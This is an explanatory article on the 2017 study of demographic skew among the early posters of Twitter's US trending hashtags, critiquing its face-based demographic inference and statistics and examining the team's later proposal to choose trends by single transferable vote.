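# Demographic bias in Twitter's trending topics: the 2017 study by Niloy Ganguly and colleagues

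## How the study identified the people behind a trend

Twitter (now X) listed hashtags and phrases as trending when their use suddenly jumped in a country or city. In *Who Makes Trends?*, Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017) studied who posted about these topics before they trended. They inferred the gender, race and age of about 1.7 million American users and compared each trend's early posters with that population. For most trends, the early posters' demographics differed from the population's, and middle-aged Black women were heavily underrepresented in more trends than any other group.

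Abhijnan Chakraborty, Johnnatan Messias, Fabrício Benevenuto, Saptarshi Ghosh, Niloy Ganguly and Krishna Gummadi published the paper in May 2017 in the proceedings of the International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media. Ganguly, the fifth author, was one of three from the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur. Messias and Benevenuto worked at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, and Gummadi at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. The paper does not list individual contributions, so its findings are credited to the whole team. Ganguly, Chakraborty, Ghosh and Gummadi had already written together on coverage bias in trending news stories (2015) and on which topics reach people through social media (2016).

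### How a topic reached the list

Twitter's software looked for sudden growth, so a topic with a large but steady following could stay off the list indefinitely. This puzzled users, and in 2010 some of them suspected the company of blocking #wikileaks. Twitter replied in a post that an algorithm tracks how often people mention each term and picks those whose volume rises sharply compared with an average day. It said #wikileaks had trended before, but the conversation was not growing fast enough that week. The post gives no threshold or formula. Chakraborty and colleagues cite it to explain how Twitter selected the trends in their 2016 data.

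According to a help page from July 2014, Twitter by default tailored each user's trends to their location and the accounts they followed, but users who chose a specific place saw an untailored list for it. The team collected the untailored list for the United States, so their results apply to that list, and many users will have seen different trends.

Twitter displayed trends prominently on its home page, and news organisations wrote stories about them, a practice called "hashtag journalism". The first people to post on a topic could therefore reach an audience far larger than their own followers. Earlier researchers had mostly sorted trends into categories or proposed other algorithms for detecting them. Chakraborty and colleagues instead studied the people whose posts the algorithm receives, to examine what they call biases in the inputs, meaning skew that is already in the data before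 any algorithm processes it.

### Before and after

The study's two main terms, "promoter" and "adopter", depend only on when a user posted on a topic. Promoters posted before the topic reached the trending list, and adopters posted afterwards. A user who posted a hashtag to mock it before it trended therefore also counts as a promoter.

One example is #themasters, the hashtag for the Masters golf tournament, which trended in the United States on 6 April 2017. *Characterizing Interconnections and Linguistic Patterns in Twitter* (Afonso, 2017), the master's thesis of the study's second author, who signs it with his full surname, gives the counts. Among the users whose demographics the team could infer, 420 posted the hashtag before it trended (the promoters) and 3,015 posted it afterwards (the adopters). The two groups together contain 3,225 different people, so about 210 belong to both.

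To judge whether the 420 were typical, one needs something to compare them with. That is the reference population: in the 2017 study, the roughly 1.7 million US users whose gender, race and age the team could infer. (The #themasters counts come from the team's public web tool, since closed, which used a later and differently filtered collection of tweets but the same definitions.)

When a luxury music festival in the Bahamas collapsed in April 2017, #fyrefestival had only 32 identified promoters, followed by 1,363 adopters. Afonso noticed several hashtags like this and guessed that Twitter lists some well-known events even when few people have posted about them yet.

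### From 50 million users to 1.7 million

From July to September 2016, the team recorded Twitter's free feed of 1% of all tweets, collecting more than 340 million tweets from around 50 million users worldwide. Over the same months, they retrieved Twitter's current US trends every five minutes and collected 11,797 topics. Of these, 5,810 were hashtags. The rest were multi-word phrases, which the team left out for simplicity.

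The feed sampled tweets rather than people, so the reference population leans towards heavy users. *Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users* (Alizadeh, Zare and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier researchers had reverse-engineered the method and found that a tweet entered the feed if it reached Twitter's servers within a window of a few milliseconds. If that amounts to a one-in-a-hundred draw, the chance of appearing at least once is about 10% for someone who posts ten tweets in three months and about 87% for someone who posts 200. The number of tweets per user also differs by race. In a subset of about 304,000 users, Afonso found a median of 8,245 tweets for Black users, 5,544 for Asian users and 3,637 for White users. The feed was still probably the best source available. When Alizadeh and colleagues compared four ways of sampling American users in 2022,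 it did best at producing a sample that could represent the US population.

Next the team selected users who were probably in the US and had a usable picture of their face. *White, Man, and Highly Followed* (Messias, Vikatos and Benevenuto, 2017), a sister paper on the same reference population, gives the fullest account of this step. Fewer than 2% of users share coordinates, so the researchers first kept accounts set to a US time zone and then removed those whose profile named a place outside the US, such as Montreal. This left 6,286,477 likely Americans. In December 2016 the researchers collected the profile pictures and dropped users who had no picture of their own or had changed it since the first collection. Finally, they dropped users if the software found no face in their picture, or more than one. This left 1,670,863 users, a little over a quarter of the likely Americans.

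The two papers give different counts for the middle of this sequence. Chakraborty and colleagues report around 4 million US users with valid picture addresses, while Messias and colleagues discarded 4,317,834 users at that point and had only 1,968,643 left. One paper may mislabel a count, though neither mentions the difference. The final number is the same in both, so the comparison with promoters is unaffected, but the share of pictures that passed the face filter is about 42% by the first count and about 85% by the second. Jung, An and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures*, found identifiable people in only about 30% of some 10,000 Twitter pictures, which makes the lower figure seem more plausible.

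The team also limited its analysis to the 1,430 hashtags with at least 100 identified promoters, about a quarter of those it had collected. Because the feed was a 1% sample, 100 promoters correspond to roughly 10,000 posts by people with a usable photo. The remaining trends had therefore built up a lot of traffic before they reached the list. A hashtag like #fyrefestival, with 32 identified promoters, would have been excluded.

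Chakraborty and colleagues set the resulting population beside census figures:

| Group | US population (%) | Identified US Twitter users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 49.2 | 46.9 |
| Women | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| White | 72.4 | 67.9 |
| Black | 12.6 | 13.7 |
| Asian | 4.8 | 18.3 |
| Adolescent (13–19) | 13.6 | 29.3 |
| Young (20–39) | 26.7 | 61.2 |
| Mid-aged (40–64) | 33.2 | 9.3 |
| Old (65 and over) | 13.5 | 0.2 |

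The columns are not fully comparable because the Twitter shares add up to 100% within each attribute, whereas the census column leaves out children under 13 and the roughly one-tenth of the population outside the three racial categories. If we count only those three categories, Black Americans make up about 14.0% of the country and their apparent surplus on Twitter disappears, but Asian Americans are still overrepresented more than threefold.

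The study leaves out users whose profile picture showed a pet, a logo, a group of friends or Twitter's default image, both from the reference population and from the promoters of a trend. Only about 3,300 users were over 65, too few for the team to analyse separately. The software had no category for Hispanic users, so it sorted them into one of its three races.

The figures for Black users also conflict, which affects the group at the centre of the study's main result. Chakraborty and colleagues put Black women at 7.13% of the reference population and Black men at 6.55%. Afonso, counting the same 1,670,863 users, gives 6.45% for Black women and 7.84% for Black men. The study treats a group as under-represented in a trend when its share of promoters falls below 80% of its reference share. For Black women, that threshold is 5.7% using the first figure and 5.2% using the second, so the choice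 of figure would change whether they count as under-represented in some trends.

### Gender, race and age from a photograph

Few people state their age or race on Twitter, and the usual ways of inferring demographics failed. Patterns such as "21 yr old" appeared in the profiles of 0.2% of users, and earlier researchers had found that two thirds of the users in their own dataset didn't give a proper name that could be used to guess their gender. The team therefore sent the profile pictures to Face++, a commercial face-analysis service built on deep learning. For each face, it returned a gender (male or female), a race (White, Black or Asian) and an estimated age in years. The team sorted the ages into the four groups in the table, which follow the adult stages of life described by the psychologist Erik Erikson.

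To check these labels, the team had three volunteers label 100 randomly chosen pictures and took the majority view as correct. Face++ matched it in 88% of cases for gender, 79% for race and 68% for age group. The age figure rises to 83% if either of two neighbouring age groups counts as correct when Face++'s own error range includes the border between them. The volunteers also found age hard. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 1.0 for gender, 0.865 for race and 0.58 for age.

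Face++ reported an average confidence of 95% for gender and 86% for race, which is higher than its agreement with the volunteers' labels. The check itself is weak evidence because it used only 100 pictures. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points for gender, 8 for race and 9 for age. A random sample of that size would include about seven Black women, and quite possibly none who were middle-aged, so the check can't show how often Face++ classified the study's most important group correctly.

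It also tests only whether the label fits the picture, and users can put up a photo of somebody else. Jung and colleagues judged that about 80% of the Twitter pictures in which Face++ found a face probably showed the account holder.

Much the same group later tested Face++ more broadly in *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2018), which lists the trending-topics study among those that had relied on the service. Face++ identified gender correctly in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the photo collection. It was right about race in 93% of cases, but this was on 100 clear pictures of celebrities, and the authors caution that the result may not hold for poorer images. It placed only 28% to 41% of faces in the correct age bracket, but those brackets were narrower than the team's four groups, so the figures do not contradict the earlier 68%.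 For the celebrities, even the top of the age range that Face++ gave was on average 1.6 years too low. Celebrities may look young for their age, but if Face++ also mistook ordinary users in their forties for people in their thirties, the mid-aged share in the table is small partly because of that error.

None of these tests breaks the errors down by race and gender together. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) comes close, reporting errors by skin type and gender. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries by skin type. They ran the portraits through three commercial gender classifiers in April and May 2017, a few months after the Twitter team had collected its pictures. One of the three, Face++, misclassified the gender of 34.5% of darker-skinned women, 6.0% of lighter-skinned women, 0.8% of lighter-skinned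 men and 0.7% of darker-skinned men.

Skin type is not the same as race, and many Black Americans have fairly light skin, so the 34.5% error rate may not apply to Black women on Twitter. But official portraits are easy to classify, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less controlled photos. Face++ probably classified many Black women in the reference population as Black men.

All of this concerns an old version of Face++. In *Notice* (2018), the company announced on 28 June a newer version of its face detection with more accurate attributes. Its documentation still included ethnicity that November, according to a blog post, *Race and Ethnicity Prediction In The Perspective of AI Ethics* (2019). By December 2025 the product page, Face++'s *Face Attributes*, listed age and gender among many other attributes but neither race nor ethnicity. Microsoft has gone further, retiring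 gender inference from its own face service and restricting age inference to approved uses. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in February 2023, as Alizadeh and colleagues note. Anyone repeating the study now would need another source for the tweets and probably another for the race labels.

### What wrong labels do to the comparison

Such errors do not necessarily invalidate the study, because the same software labelled both the promoters and the reference population, and the result depends on the comparison between them.

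Suppose the software recognises 80% of a group's members and wrongly assigns 2% of everyone else to the group. If the group's true share of a crowd is *p*, its measured share is 0.80*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*). A group that makes up 10% of the reference population would be measured at 8.0% + 1.8% = 9.8%. If the same group makes up 5% of a trend's promoters, its measured share there would be 4.0% + 1.9% = 5.9%. Its share among promoters would then appear to be about 60% of its reference share, when the true figure is 50%.

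If the error rates are the same in both crowds, the errors make the measured gap smaller than the real one, so the study will tend to miss real under-representation. Missing some members of a group cuts both of its shares by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. But wrongly including other people adds almost the same amount to both shares, which raises the smaller share by a larger proportion. For example, a group that makes up 7.5% of promoters and 10% of the reference population falls below the study's 80% line, but its measured shares of 7.85% and 9.8% give a ratio of 80.1%, just above it.

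The comparison can mislead if the software recognizes a group's members less reliably among the promoters than in the reference population. Suppose a group makes up 10% of both, and the software correctly identifies 80% of its members in the reference population but only 60% among the promoters. If it also wrongly assigns 2% of everyone else to the group in both populations, the measured shares are 9.8% and 7.8%. Their ratio is just under 80%, so the group counts as under-represented even though its actual share is the same in both.

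Error rates could differ in this way for several reasons. Fans who promote a singer's hashtag may use the singer's face as their profile picture. If many of a trend's promoters are in their early forties, small errors in estimated age could put them in the wrong group, because the border is at 40. And if the errors followed the pattern in *Gender Shades*, some of the Black women promoting a trend would be counted as Black men.

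These quirks vary by topic, though, and many of them should raise the numbers as often as they lower them. To produce a shortfall for the same group across hundreds of trends, the software would have to miss that group's members more often among promoters than among other users in most of those trends. There is no obvious reason why it would, but nobody measured this. Measuring it would have required a second set of hand-labelled pictures from promoters alone, and the team's 100 came from the whole dataset.

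## What the study found and how strong the evidence is

Chakraborty and colleagues reported four results. First, the promoters of most trends differed demographically from the reference population. Second, some groups were under-represented in many more trends than others. Third, the people who adopted a topic after it trended resembled the population more closely than its promoters did. Fourth, different groups promoted different topics. The first result is the most secure, leaving aside the errors in the photo labels. The other three are weaker because they are based on small samples.

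### Most crowds differed from the population

To judge whether chance could explain the difference between a trend's promoters and the population, the team used Fisher's exact test. For gender, it starts from four counts: *N*₁ men and *N*₂ women among the promoters, and *N*₃ men and *N*₄ women in the reference population. Suppose that men and women are equally likely to promote the topic. With the totals held fixed, the probability of exactly this split is

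P = C(*N*₁ + *N*₃, *N*₁) × C(*N*₂ + *N*₄, *N*₂) / C(*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₃ + *N*₄, *N*₁ + *N*₂),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. Adding the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the observed one gives the p-value. Chakraborty and colleagues called a difference significant when the p-value was below 0.05, and the test has an extended form for attributes with more than two groups, such as race and age.

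| Attributes compared | Trends whose promoters differed significantly (%) |
|---|---|
| Gender | 61.23 |
| Race | 80.19 |
| Age | 76.54 |
| Gender and race | 82.44 |
| Gender and age | 83.07 |
| Race and age | 83.91 |
| Gender, race and age | 88.25 |

About 5% of the 1,430 trends, or roughly 70, would look significant by chance alone. The lowest figure in the table is twelve times that, so the crowds behind most trends differed from the population.

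This is less surprising than it may sound, because the test checks whether the promoters could be a random draw from all American users, and nobody would expect that of golf fans or people watching *The Bachelorette*. Significance also depends on the number of promoters. With 100 promoters, the share of men has to differ from the population's 46.9% by about 10 percentage points to be significant, but with 1,000 promoters 3 points are enough. The percentages printed for #Freedom, which trended on Independence Day in 2016, fit a crowd of 187, of whom 101 were men. That is 54%, seven points above the population, but the difference just misses significance, with a p-value of about 0.06. The paper doesn't give the spread of promoter counts, so readers can't tell much from the 88.25% alone about how skewed the trends were.

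The paper's scatter plots give a better idea of how large the gaps were. They show some trends with no Black promoters and others with no middle-aged promoters. The chance of finding no Black users in a random draw of 100 users is about 1 in 2.5 million, so at least some of the gaps were large.

Men exceeded their population share among the promoters of 53.25% of trends and fell short in the other 46.75%, so male-leaning and female-leaning trends were almost equally common. The racial gaps more often went in one direction. White users exceeded their share in 65% of trends, according to Gummadi's lecture slides *Understanding, Predicting, & Influencing Human Decision Making*, whereas random draws would give about half.

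### Which groups fell below the 80% line

Women make up 53.1% of the reference population, so under the 80% rule they count as under-represented when they make up less than 42.5% of a trend's promoters.

The threshold comes from US employment law, where the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses it to judge whether a company's hiring has an adverse impact on a minority. If a company hires 10% of its White applicants and 7% of its Black applicants, the ratio of the hiring rates is 70%, which is below the 80% threshold. Under the federal guidelines, a gap of more than a fifth may still not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Chakraborty and colleagues did not adopt this exception. Their definition covers any trend with a shortfall of more than a fifth, even if the shortfall is not significant under Fisher's test.

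By this rule, women were under-represented in more trends than men were, although women are the larger group. Black, Asian, adolescent and middle-aged users were also under-represented. Black women were the most under-represented group when the team combined race and gender, and middle-aged Black women were the most under-represented when it added age.

A small group can easily fall below the line by luck. If Black women have the same age mix as other users, middle-aged Black women make up 7.13% × 9.3%, or about 0.66%, of the reference population. A crowd of 100 can't contain 0.66 of a person. If it contains none, the rule flags the group, and if it contains one, the group's share is already above its population share. The paper has no check for this, but the binomial distribution shows how often the rule would flag each group if every trend's promoters were a random draw from the population:

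| Group | Share of reference population (%) | Flagged by chance with 100 promoters (%) | Flagged by chance with 1,000 promoters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53.1 | 2 | under 1 |
| Men | 46.9 | 3 | under 1 |
| White | 67.9 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Asian | 18.3 | 16 | under 1 |
| Black | 13.7 | 18 | under 1 |
| Young | 61.2 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Adolescent | 29.3 | 10 | under 1 |
| Mid-aged | 9.3 | 28 | 2 |
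| Black women | 7.13 | 27 | 4 |
| Mid-aged Black women | 0.66 | 51 | 35 |

This check doesn't undermine the gender result, because chance would flag men slightly more often than women and the study found the opposite. Posting less doesn't explain women's shortfall either. In the subset of users whose tweets Afonso collected, women had posted 12,933 tweets on average and men 11,625. Women were also under-represented in trends that members of the team collected in 2017.

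The rankings by race and age are less secure. Random draws would also rank Black and Asian users far above White users, and the middle-aged and adolescents far above the young. For race, at least, the finding that White users exceeded their share in 65% of trends is evidence that doesn't depend on the 80% rule. Black users also posted much more than White users, so one would expect more of them among promoters, not fewer.

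Much of the reported under-representation of middle-aged Black women could be noise. In trends with about 100 promoters, they would rank near the top for under-representation even if every group promoted topics at the same rate. With 1,000 promoters, they would still appear under-represented by chance 35% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 to bring that down to 5%. Only a quarter of the hashtags reached the minimum of 100 identified promoters, so many of those that did probably had no more than a few hundred.

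Chance doesn't explain why Black women ranked above Black men, though. The two groups are about the same size, and with 100 promoters chance would flag the men more often (35% against 27%). But the conflicting counts of Black users matter here. If Afonso's figures for the reference population are right, Black women's share of a crowd that matched the population exactly would be 90% of the share Chakraborty and colleagues give for them, and Black men's would be 120%. The women would then start much closer to the 80% line than the men.

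Counting trends instead of people can also make a group look underrepresented when it isn't. Imagine 100 trends of equal size. In ten of them, 60% of the promoters are Black, and in the other 90, 8.6% are. Across all 100 trends, 13.7% of promoters are Black, which is exactly their population share, yet the rule flags Black users as underrepresented in 90 trends. Any group that gathers around its own topics will tend to produce this pattern. The paper's count therefore can't establish that Black users were scarce among promoters overall. That would require their share of all promoters combined, which the paper does not report.

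### Adopters looked more like the population

To compare the crowds before and after a topic trended, the team measured how far each was from the reference population. The divergence of topic *i* is the Euclidean distance between two lists of group shares:

Divergence*ᵢ* = ‖*dᵢ* − *dᵣ*‖ = √ Σ*ⱼ* (*dᵢⱼ* − *dᵣⱼ*)²,

where *dᵢⱼ* is group *j*'s share of the people posting on the topic and *dᵣⱼ* is its share of the reference population. For example, the promoters of #GodBlessAmerica were 80.7% White, 10.3% Black and 9.0% Asian. These shares differ from the population's by 0.128, −0.034 and −0.093, which gives a distance of 0.16.

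On average, adopters had a lower divergence than promoters. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that once a topic trends, a much wider population takes it up.

Part of this fall would appear even if the makeup of the crowd never changed, because small samples tend to differ more from the population than large ones. For a random draw of *n* users, the typical distance is √((1 − Σ*p*²)/*n*), where the *p* are the population shares. For race this comes to about 0.07 with 100 users and 0.02 with 1,000. Adopters can greatly outnumber promoters; #themasters had about seven times as many. With at least 100 promoters per trend, sampling noise can account for a fall of at most about 0.07 in average racial divergence, and less if the crowds really were skewed. The team could have removed this effect by randomly sampling as many adopters as promoters for each trend, but they report no such step.

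The real demographic difference between promoters and adopters may be larger than the measured one, because some people count as both. About half of the promoters of #themasters posted again after it trended, so they were also counted as adopters. This overlap makes the two groups look more alike than they would if each person were counted only once.

The trending list may not have caused any of the change. News of a shooting or an election spreads whether or not Twitter lists a hashtag about it. Rotabi and Kleinberg, in *The Status Gradient of Trends in Social Media*, describe how users with different activity levels join a trend at different stages. Since posting activity differs by race, a shift from heavy to light users would change the racial mix of a hashtag's users even without a trending list. A fair test would compare listed hashtags with others that grew about as fast but never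 made the list.

### Different crowds promoted different topics

Many of the trends that leaned heavily towards one group were of special interest to that group. Most promoters of #playstationmeeting were men, and most promoters of #BacheloretteFinale were women. #OneAfricaMusicFest was more popular among Black users, and #FlyInNYC, about a concert by the South Korean group GOT7, was more popular among Asian users. Middle-aged users tended to promote political topics such as #HillaryHealth and #TrumpInDetroit. The team chose these examples by looking through the trends, and the paper doesn't report how common such cases were.

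When an event concerned everyone, demographic groups tended to promote different hashtags about it. On 7 July 2016, people in Dallas were protesting against the police killings of two Black men, Alton Sterling and Philando Castile, when a Black army veteran shot and killed five police officers. Over two days around the shooting, 57% of the promoters of #BlackLivesMatter were Black and 29% were White, while 13% of the promoters of #PoliceLivesMatter were Black and 74% were White.

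The paper gives these shares to two decimal places, which is precise enough to work out how many people they describe. The figures for #BlackLivesMatter include 57.14%, 28.57% and 21.43%, which are 8, 4 and 3 out of 14. Those for #PoliceLivesMatter fit 38 people. Larger crowds could give the same percentages, but the smallest that would meet the team's minimum of 100 promoters are 112 people for #BlackLivesMatter, with every count a multiple of eight, and 114 for #PoliceLivesMatter, with every count a multiple of three. The crowds were therefore almost certainly 14 and 38 people. Of the seven Dallas hashtags in the paper, only #DallasPoliceShootings, with 166 promoters, meets the minimum.

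Even so, the contrast between the two hashtags is probably real. Fisher's test comparing 8 Black promoters out of 14 with 5 out of 38 gives a p-value of about 0.003, but the team chose the example after seeing the data, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The samples are also too small to estimate the shares precisely. With 14 people, the true share of Black promoters behind #BlackLivesMatter could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

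#BattleBots is a doubtful member of the set. Chakraborty and colleagues treat it as one perspective on the shooting, presumably because of the police robot, but it is also the name of a televised robot-fighting contest, and its promoters may simply have been watching that.

The paper's descriptions of crowds can also mislead. It says that middle-aged Black people promoted #AmericaWasNeverGreat on Independence Day, but 63% of the hashtag's promoters were White and only 11% were middle-aged. Black users and middle-aged users each made up a larger share of the promoters than of the population, but the figures do not show whether the Black promoters were the middle-aged ones.

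*Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism* (2020) supports the broader idea that groups bring different concerns to the same event. It found that Black women's tweets often offered emotional support and criticised unequal treatment by the police and courts, while white women and men wrote more about harassment by public figures and about politics in general.

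### From few promoters to less visibility

If groups promote different topics, a group with few promoters may lose visibility. People post about what matters to them, so fewer of that group's topics would reach the trending list. Fewer users would then see those topics, and journalists would have less reason to write about them. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that trends may have a "glass ceiling", the term for the barriers that women face at the top of organisations.

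The study measured only who posted before a topic trended. It did not measure how many people saw the topic, which later audits of the platform did. A group can also benefit from a trend that others promoted. For example, women who care about prison reform benefit when #PrisonStrike trends, whoever posted it first. Afonso provides separate evidence of unequal visibility, finding that White users and men tended to have more followers, but follower counts don't measure views either.

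The study also cannot show whether Twitter's algorithm contributed to the gaps. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, whose team included three authors of the trends study, had worked out how to separate the two sources for political searches on Twitter. They scored each tweet's political leaning on a scale from −1 (Republican) to 1 (Democratic). Input bias is the average score of all tweets that match a query, and output bias is the average in the ranked results, with more weight on the top places. The rest is the algorithm's doing:

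ranking bias = output bias − input bias.

For "Bernie Sanders", the output bias was 0.71 and the input bias was 0.55, so the ranking added 0.16. For "Ted Cruz", the ranking bias was −0.37. Gummadi concluded from such figures that Twitter's ranking shifted results, but not consistently towards one party.

For trends, the input would be all the hashtags in use, and the output those that Twitter listed. Suppose Black women make up 7% of users and 5% of the promoters of trends. If they also make up 5% of the people behind hashtags that never trended, the gap already existed in what people posted. If they make up 7% of that group, Twitter's selection probably created the gap. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their work as a study of inputs, but they looked only at hashtags that had trended. The 340 million tweets they collected must have contained many hashtags that had not, so they could have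 attempted the comparison.

An older press claim seems to contradict the study. Essence's *How Do Black People Use Twitter?* recounts Slate writer Farhad Manjoo's argument that topics started by Black users, or "blacktags", generally dominated Twitter's trends. Critics objected that he had judged participants' race only by their profile pictures.

Manjoo's account and the study's finding could both be true. Manjoo wrote several years before the study, when Twitter's users were different. In May 2011, 25% of online Black adults in the US used Twitter, compared with 9% of online White adults, according to Heimlich (2011), in *Twitter-Adoption Gap*. As the example of the 100 trends shows, a group can also drive some very prominent trends and still fall below the 80% line in most others. Manjoo's explanation was that young Black users followed, retweeted and replied to one another more than other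 users did. Such a close-knit group is well placed to produce the sudden jump in use that Twitter's software looked for.

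## The proposed remedy: choosing trends by election

In lectures in 2017, Gummadi presented the results on trends and then raised the open question of how a platform could give each group a share of its recommendations proportional to its size. In his slides, he suggested collecting and counting ranked ballots from a weighted random sample of users. He, Ganguly and Chakraborty developed the idea with Gourab Patro and Patrick Loiseau. *Equality of Voice* (Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues, 2018) treats Twitter's trending list as the result of an election held every 15 minutes, with hashtags as candidates and posts as votes. The team presented the paper at a conference on algorithmic fairness in January 2019.

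### Few voters, many candidates

The team collected a new 1% sample of US tweets from February to July 2017, containing more than 230 million from about 15 million users. On average, 0.052% of these users took part in a 15-minute cycle in July. Of those who did, 35% voted once, and the rest used several hashtags or repeated one. The vote in an average cycle was split among at least 3,000 hashtags, so most trends had the support of under 0.001% of users.

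These percentages exaggerate the problem because they compare the people whose tweets were sampled during 15 minutes with everyone sampled over six months. The 0.052% is about 7,800 people. If the sample included one tweet in a hundred, as many as 780,000 people may have posted hashtags in those 15 minutes, or about 5% of 15 million. Likewise, the 0.001% is 150 people in the sample and could represent up to 15,000. The true shares could be up to a hundred times larger, but the diagnosis holds because most users still had no say in any one cycle.

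The figure for repeat voting is also less alarming than it looks, because most of the extra votes probably came from several hashtags in one tweet. Someone who posted ten tweets in 15 minutes and appeared in the sample would appear more than once only about 4% of the time. The team did not know whether Twitter counted repeated posts by the same person.

### Three criteria for a fair list

Chakraborty and colleagues took three criteria from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. The first, equality of voice, requires every user to count equally, including those who post nothing.

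Proportional representation requires the winners to reflect the divisions among the voters. Its formal version uses the Droop quota, which for *n* voters and *K* winners is

quota = ⌊*n* / (*K* + 1)⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is the smallest number of votes that *K* candidates can all reach but *K* + 1 cannot. If a group as large as *q* quotas ranks one set of candidates above all others, at least *q* of the winners must come from that set.

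The team calls the third criterion anti-plurality: no item that a majority of users rank near the bottom should win.

Anti-plurality can conflict with proportional representation. With ten winners, the quota is just over one eleventh of the voters, or 9.1%. If 10% of users rank an extremist hashtag first and the other 90% rank it last, it must win under proportional representation, which violates anti-plurality. The team's chosen method, the single transferable vote (STV), would elect it. Chakraborty and colleagues mention this exception but still describe STV as satisfying both criteria.

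### A worked example

The paper illustrates STV with 100 voters who rank five items and elect two. Items 1 and 2 belong to one category and items 3 and 4 to another, while item 5 represents an extreme opinion. Each category gets 39 first-choice votes and item 5 gets 22. The other 78 voters all rank item 5 last.

Plurality voting elects the two items with the most first-choice votes, item 1 with 30 and item 5 with 22. Items 3 and 4 split their category's vote 20 to 19, so both lose to item 5, which 78% of voters like least.

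Under STV, an item needs a quota of ⌊100/3⌋ + 1 = 34 votes to win. If no item reaches the quota, the one with the fewest votes drops out and its votes pass to its supporters' next choices. When an item wins, its votes above the quota pass on in the same way.

| Item | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 39 (wins) | – | – |
| 2 | 9 (drops out) | – | – | – |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 (drops out) | – |
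| 4 | 19 | 19 | 24 | 44 (wins) |
| 5 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

The nine votes for item 2 go to item 1, which wins with 39. Its five surplus votes go to item 4. Item 3 is now last, and its 20 votes also go to item 4, which wins with 44.

The paper assumes where the transferred votes go. If item 1's surplus had gone to item 3 instead, item 4 would have been eliminated and item 3 would have won. But item 5 can't win wherever the votes go. The 78 voters who ranked it last make up more than two quotas, so both winners must come from the other four items.

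### Guessing how silent users would vote

Single transferable vote (STV) requires ranked votes, and users won't rank thousands of hashtags every 15 minutes. The team therefore inferred each user's ranking. Most users posted too little for their tweets to show what interested them. Likes and retweets were also too sparse, since only 21% of tweets received any.

Instead, the team inferred people's interests from the accounts they follow, building on *Inferring User Interests in the Twitter Social Network* (2014), which Ganguly co-wrote with Bhattacharya, Zafar and others. That paper's method uses Twitter's Lists, which are named groups of accounts compiled by users. It treats an account as an expert on politics, for example, if the word "politics" appears at least ten times in the names or descriptions of the Lists containing that account. It treats anyone who follows at least three such experts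 as interested in the topic.

A hashtag gets its topics from the experts who post it. The score of hashtag *h* for user *u* is then

*A*(*u*, *h*) = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *U*(*u*, *i*) × *T*(*i*, *j*) × *H*(*h*, *j*),

where *U* is the user's interest in topic *i*, *H* is the weight of topic *j* in the hashtag, and *T* measures how far the two topics share the same experts. Sorting the scores gives a ranking. If the user has posted any of the hashtags during the cycle, those go to the top.

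This works for people who never post, as long as they follow enough experts. Bhattacharya and colleagues could infer interests for 77% of the 38.4 million accounts they collected, and nearly all the others followed at most one account. *Equality of Voice* does not explain how such users would vote.

To check its inferred rankings, the team asked ten volunteers to rank ten hashtags in each of 15 cycles. It compared the volunteers' rankings with the inferred ones using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ was 0.702, meaning that about 85% of hashtag pairs were in the same order in both rankings. The team reports a τ of 0.317 for a random order.

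That second number is strange. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*, τ has an expected value of 0 when two rankings are independent. For ten items its standard deviation is about 0.25, so an average over 150 random rankings should fall within about 0.04 of zero. The team doesn't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps their baseline shuffled only the hashtags a volunteer hadn't posted and kept the others at the top. Getting one or two of the ten right in this way would be enough to produce such a value. In that case the 0.702 includes the same advantage, and the inference deserves less credit than that figure suggests.

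The volunteers were also active Twitter users. The method matters most for silent ones, and nobody checked it on them.

### The test on Twitter

The team ran elections for every 15-minute cycle in July 2017. The candidates were the 1,000 hashtags whose use had jumped most since the previous cycle, and the voters were a random sample of 300,000 users. Chakraborty and colleagues compared five lists:

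- weighted voting, which counts every post
- plurality voting among active users, with one vote each
- plurality voting among all sampled users, using their inferred first choices
- STV among all sampled users, using their inferred rankings
- Twitter's own trends

The researchers counted a user as satisfied if at least one of the user's top ten hashtags won. STV satisfied more than 70% of users, while Twitter's list and both methods based on active users each satisfied fewer than 50%. Ten hashtags drawn at random from the 1,000 would satisfy about 10%.

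However, plurality voting among all users also passed 70%, so most of the gain in satisfaction seems to come from giving everyone a vote rather than from the more elaborate counting.

The team also measured how many users disliked the winning hashtags. A user was counted as disliking a hashtag if it was in the bottom tenth of their inferred ranking. On average, 25% of users disliked a hashtag chosen by weighted voting, and about 5% disliked one chosen by Twitter or by plurality voting among active users. Close to zero disliked one chosen by the two methods that counted everyone. By definition, an average of 10% would dislike a random hashtag, so Twitter's list was better than chance on this measure. The paper's most striking examples, such as #exterminate_syrians, won under weighted voting or plurality voting among active users. The paper does not show that Twitter listed them.

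These two measures favour the methods that count everyone, because the team scored all the lists against the same inferred rankings that those methods used to pick their winners. If those rankings don't match what people want, STV will still appear to satisfy them.

The demographic results are better evidence because they depend on who posted each hashtag. Under most of the methods, women were under-represented among the users of more than 40% of the chosen hashtags, and men were under-represented among the users of about 15%. STV sharply reduced the figure for women and slightly raised the figure for men, leaving the two almost equal. It also considerably reduced the under-representation of Black and Asian users. On average, the users of its hashtags diverged least from the reference population.

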